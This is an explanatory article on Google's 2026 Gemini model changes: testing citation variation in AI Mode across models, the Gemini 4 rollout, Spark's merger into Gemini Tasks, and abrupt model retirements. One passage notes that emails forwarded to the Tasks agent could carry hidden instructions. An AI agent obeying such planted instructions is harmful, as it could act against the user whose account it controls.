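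The size of the effect depends on the questions and the method. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity, while Schulte and colleagues found 0.51 for Gemini and 0.28 for Perplexity. The 0.32 figure for AI Mode is therefore only a rough guide, and anyone comparing models would need to measure the overlap again with their own questions.

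*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of how AI search uses Reddit, found that repeated queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers used similar language. In Common Sense Media's history tests, however, 43% of repeated, identical queries to AI Mode and AI Overviews produced answers that differed materially, for instance in accuracy or depth.

### Comparing 3.7 Flash, Auto and Pro

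Many website owners track whether AI Mode cites their pages. Search Engine Journal suggested using the new menu option to find out why the citations vary, by running the same query on 3.7 Flash, Auto and Pro and comparing the results. This is a sensible idea, but one run on each setting would not be enough. If the answers from 3.7 Flash and Pro shared only four of their eight links, that would not show that the choice of model mattered, because two runs on the same model would differ by about as much.

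The tester needs to know how much each model's links vary between runs. Ten runs on each of two models produce 45 pairs of answers within each model and 100 pairs across the two. If the average similarity is 0.32 within each model and 0.31 across them, the choice of model hardly affects the links. If the average across models is only 0.15, the choice clearly affects them.

The 100 pairs come from only 20 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate comparisons. One way to allow for this is to shuffle the model names among the 20 answers several thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. If shuffled names rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

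One question is also too few, because the Swiss study found that some questions gave nearly the same sources every time, with a similarity above 0.8, while others stayed below 0.2. Eight questions on three settings with ten runs each would take 240 searches, and Pro has a daily limit, so the test might last several days. Alternating between the settings would reduce the risk of mistaking a change in Google's index during the test for a difference between models.

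The wording of a query has to stay exactly the same between runs. When *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) made small edits to queries for AI Overviews without changing their meaning, the similarity of the ranked sources fell to 0.49, 29% lower than for two runs of the same query. Each run in AI Mode should also start a new conversation, since the model takes earlier questions into account, and the tester should turn off personalised recommendations. Fernandez recommends recording the date, language, country, account type and exact links.

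Auto's results are hard to interpret in such a test. If Auto always used 3.7 Flash, its results would match that model's. If it switched between models, its answers might vary more than either model's alone. A match with 3.7 Flash would not prove that Auto was using it, because different models can cite the same pages.

Comparing links also does not show which model is right more often. To measure that, the tester needs questions with known answers. About 1,000 questions for each model would be enough to confirm a difference between 90% and 95% accuracy.

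The menu in Stein's next screenshot, on 2 September, listed a newer model and no longer showed 3.7 Flash. If that menu was complete, outsiders had less than three weeks to run any of these tests. Search Engine Journal advised its readers to log the model's name with every test. This has since become harder because AI Mode's header no longer displays the name, as Schwartz (2026) reported in November in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*.

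## September to December 2026: newer models, and Spark merged into the Gemini chat

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the newest model in AI Mode for 19 days. On 2 September Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and offered it to the same subscribers. By early December Google had also released four models of the next generation, Gemini 4, which it named after chemical elements instead of using the labels Flash and Pro.

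| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got it in AI Mode | Option or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Pro and Ultra subscribers, in English | Option |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pro and Ultra subscribers, in English | Option |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Pro and Ultra subscribers | Option |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Ultra subscribers | Option |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | All users worldwide | Default |
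| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon | Pro and Ultra subscribers | Option |

Carbon went only to Ultra subscribers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) first describes the model as available to paid subscribers, which would include Pro, but it also quotes Google's announcement and posts by Robby Stein and his colleague Rajan Patel, all of which mention only Ultra. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that only Ultra subscribers had access, with a daily limit.

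Google did not explain the restriction. Cost is a plausible reason, because developers paid the same price per token for Carbon and Argon, but Carbon can use more tokens on a hard question.

### Two routes into AI Mode

Google added five models to the subscribers' menu between 14 August and 3 December, an average of one every four weeks. It changed the default model only every five or six months, to Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and Hydrogen in November.

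None of the five models in the subscribers' menu has become the default so far. Hydrogen became the default on the day of its release, without first being a subscriber option, as 3.5 Flash had in May. Schwartz, in *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out in Google Search*, expected 3.8 Flash to reach free users within weeks or months, but it did not.

Price probably separates the two groups. Hydrogen costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notes for developers. Neon costs $3 and $15. Argon and Carbon have cost $4 and $20 since their introductory prices ended on 30 November. Hydrogen, the default, is the cheapest of the four, as expected for a free product with so many users. It appears to be its generation's Flash model, though it isn't called Flash, since its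 price matches the regular price of 3.7 Flash and Google wrote Hydrogen's migration guide for developers moving from 3.8 Flash.

### The default between May and November

There is no sign that Google made 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash the default in AI Mode between 19 May and 12 November. It never announced 3.6 Flash for AI Mode, and it offered the other two only to subscribers searching in English. Most people therefore probably got answers from 3.5 Flash throughout those 25 weeks.

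Google could still have changed the model in AI Mode without announcing it, especially near the end of this period. On 8 October it withdrew 3.5 Flash from outside developers and began sending their requests to 3.6 Flash. If it did the same in AI Mode, free users had 3.6 Flash for the last five weeks of the period. Google seems to have moved Spark to 3.6 Flash in July without an announcement, so the lack of one for AI Mode is only moderate evidence that its model stayed the same.

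### What Google says Hydrogen changed in Search

Stein (2026) announced the new default in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Google called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) summarises the claims that Search should cope better with badly misspelled questions, very specific requests and questions with several parts, and should answer each part. The question about Chicago museums with four conditions is one example. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search*, gives another, of someone wanting a light laptop with a long battery life that can also edit video.

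Google also promised more images, comparison tables and small interactive tools built for the question. The improvements apply in every AI Mode language that Google's models support. People searching in Thai, who could not use 3.7 Flash in August even with a subscription, got free access to a newer model in November.

Query fan-out splits a question into several searches. Stein wrote that "Hydrogen's advanced reasoning supercharges our query fan-out technique in Search" and that it leads to a broader range of links. In August it was unclear whether the model in use influenced the searches. Stein's statement implies that the default model does, so changing the model can alter which pages AI Mode finds as well as what it writes about them.

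A broader range of links is not necessarily better. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the newer model's correct answers were harder to confirm from the links. Owen (2026) points out in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* that Google published no accuracy figures for Hydrogen in Search. Owen advises readers to treat an answer as a first draft with sources and to check the links before using it at work.

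Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, noted that the switch came two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Google ranks web pages. This timing makes the effect of the switch harder than usual to measure from outside Google, because the owner of a website that gained or lost links in AI Mode in mid-November cannot tell which change was responsible. Google also began using Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, so that feature cannot serve as an unaffected comparison.

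### Spark becomes Tasks in Gemini

While AI Mode's menu was changing, Google moved Spark from a side menu in the Gemini app into the main chat. In September, Android Authority's *Google could let Gemini punt tasks to Spark* (2026) described unfinished code in the Google app for assigning a job to Spark from Gemini's pop-up window. The redesign came on 12 October and relabelled Spark as "Task". Li's *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (2026) reported that it put two buttons, "Chat" and "Task", above the text box.

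Tasks now appear in the same list as ordinary chats. *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) reports that a "Scheduled" entry took Spark's old place in the side menu. Google is extending Skills to ordinary chats, where they replace Gems, an older way of saving instructions. Google planned to start withdrawing Gems from personal accounts in November and convert them into Skills automatically.

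The name Spark gradually fell out of use. In October the app still referred to "a new home for Spark". By late November Google's product page, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, described the same agent, with the same Skills and Schedules, without using the old name. Google did not close Spark, and subscribers who used it in August can find the same functions under Tasks.

It is less clear which models ran the agent. After August, Google next clearly named a model on 17 November, when it said the free version of Tasks ran on Hydrogen. 3.8 Flash probably replaced 3.7 Flash in September or early October, since Google had kept Spark on recent Flash models all summer and stopped offering 3.7 Flash to developers on 8 October. Changes to Antigravity, the agent software on which Spark launched, give some further support for the November date. Google made 3.7 Flash the default for developers' Antigravity agents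 on 13 August and made Hydrogen the default on 12 November. It is uncertain whether paying subscribers' tasks also run on Hydrogen.

### Free access and new powers

Woodward (2026), who heads the Gemini app at Google, announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* on 17 November that Tasks would be free for users aged 18 or over in the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. The agent thus went from Google's most expensive plan to free within six months of the launch.

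Google gave the agent new powers on the same day, starting in the US. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, lists them:

- Gemini can phone businesses, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.
- Users with a US phone number can give it jobs by text message.
- Users can forward an email to Gemini and have it act on the contents.
- Gemini can pay for purchases with a stand-in for the user's card number.

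The last item changes a safeguard from the summer, when Spark handed payments back to the user. Spark can now make the payment itself, though Google promises that users can review and approve major actions first. This is more convenient, but someone who approves a purchase without reading the details no longer has a second chance to notice a mistake. Forwarded emails could also carry hidden instructions. Google leaves connections to other apps off by default, which limits what an attacker could reach in a new user's account.

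Simons (2026) reported in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that Google extended free access to 184 more markets in early December, and that Woodward credited the new Gemini models. A cheaper or more efficient model would make it easier to offer an agent for free, though Woodward gave no figures. Kowalski (2026) adds in *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* that free users' Schedules can run at most once a day. That allows a weekly report on an office move but not an hourly check on ticket prices.

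Spark is still unavailable in Europe. Kowalski names the UK and the EU as excluded, and Woodward wrote that Google was "hoping to enable it for Europe next", without giving a date. Simons assumed that privacy rules were the obstacle. This is a guess, but it explains the exclusion of the UK and Switzerland better than the Digital Markets Act does. Nigeria, the only country outside Europe on the summer's list of exclusions, may be among the 184 new markets.

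### Google withdraws 3.7 Flash after eight weeks

Developers can no longer use Gemini 3.7 Flash through the Gemini API, the main service that connects outside programs to Google's models, or select it in Google AI Studio, the website where they try out models. Google (2026) recorded in its changelog on 8 October, eight weeks after the release, that 3.8 Flash had replaced it. A program that still requests 3.7 Flash by name gets a response from 3.8 Flash.

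According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google's list of retirements had no shutdown date for 3.7 Flash on the day of the release. The changelog contains no warning between then and 8 October, which was the model's retirement date for most purposes. The model may have lasted longer on Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses through a separate platform with its own retirement schedule.

The speed is surprising because Google had advertised that the model's introductory price would run until 31 December, so developers could reasonably have expected the model to last at least until then.

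Google's notes for developers show how much the warning time has varied this year.

| Models | Google gave notice | Access ended or rerouting began | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February | 1 June | 103 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 days |

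Google may have warned some customers by email. Oddly, Google kept 3.6 Flash and made it the replacement for 3.5 Flash. A developer who had stayed on 3.6 Flash in August instead of moving to 3.7 Flash would have avoided the October change.

### Who gains from fast replacement

People who just use Search or Tasks probably gain from the newer models. They have nothing to install and usually ask each question once, so they lose little if the next model words its answer differently. Schwartz, writing about 3.8 Flash, expected steadily improving models to make Google Search better over time. Google's tests support this, at least for the models themselves. Hydrogen's output price is also lower than 3.5 Flash's.

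Model changes pose a small risk to regular users of Tasks. A Schedule set up in July has probably run on at least three models since, and its owner could not test any of them first. This matters little for a weekly news digest, but a job that edits a shared spreadsheet is worth checking again after each change, and the user may not know the model has changed.

Companies that build on a model have more to lose. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer describes a business system that uses a model's output as a strict criterion for decisions. The customer writes that even minor changes in the output "pose a serious risk to the entire system", so switching to a newer version requires testing and planning. The post concerns a preview, a trial version that developers should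 expect to be short-lived. The argument is stronger for 3.7 Flash, which Google had labelled generally available, its term for a finished model.

A better model can still cause this kind of trouble. Suppose a shop uses a model to judge 10,000 refund requests a day, and the old model gets 9,000 right. The new model corrects 500 of the old mistakes but makes 300 new ones, so it gets 9,200 right. But the shop's staff have learned to look for the old kinds of mistakes, so nobody is checking for the new kinds, which now affect 300 customers a day.

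Rerouting can also raise costs or break a program. Google warned that Carbon may use more thinking tokens than Argon on complex tasks, which can make requests slower and more expensive even at the same price per token. It advised developers to review their time limits before 15 December. The notes also list several incompatible changes for users of the 2.5 models, including settings that the newer models no longer accept.

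Since 8 October, outside researchers have also been unable to compare the safety of 3.7 Flash with that of 3.6 Flash through the API. Tests run under the name 3.7 Flash now measure 3.8 Flash, so researchers may publish results under the wrong model name.

Google retires models partly because each one occupies computers that could run another. When it restricted access to the 2.5 models in September, it said it wanted to keep enough capacity for both old and new uses. Rerouting is also less disruptive for many customers than a shutdown, because a chatbot suddenly switched to 3.8 Flash still works instead of getting an error message.

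The customer on the forum might prefer an error, which would at least show that the model was gone. Google could serve both groups by letting developers choose between rerouting and an error, and by giving several months' notice, as it did for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Keeping old models longer would use some of its capacity. But changing a finished model on the day of the announcement leaves careful developers no time to test the replacement, and the two weeks for Argon are only slightly better.
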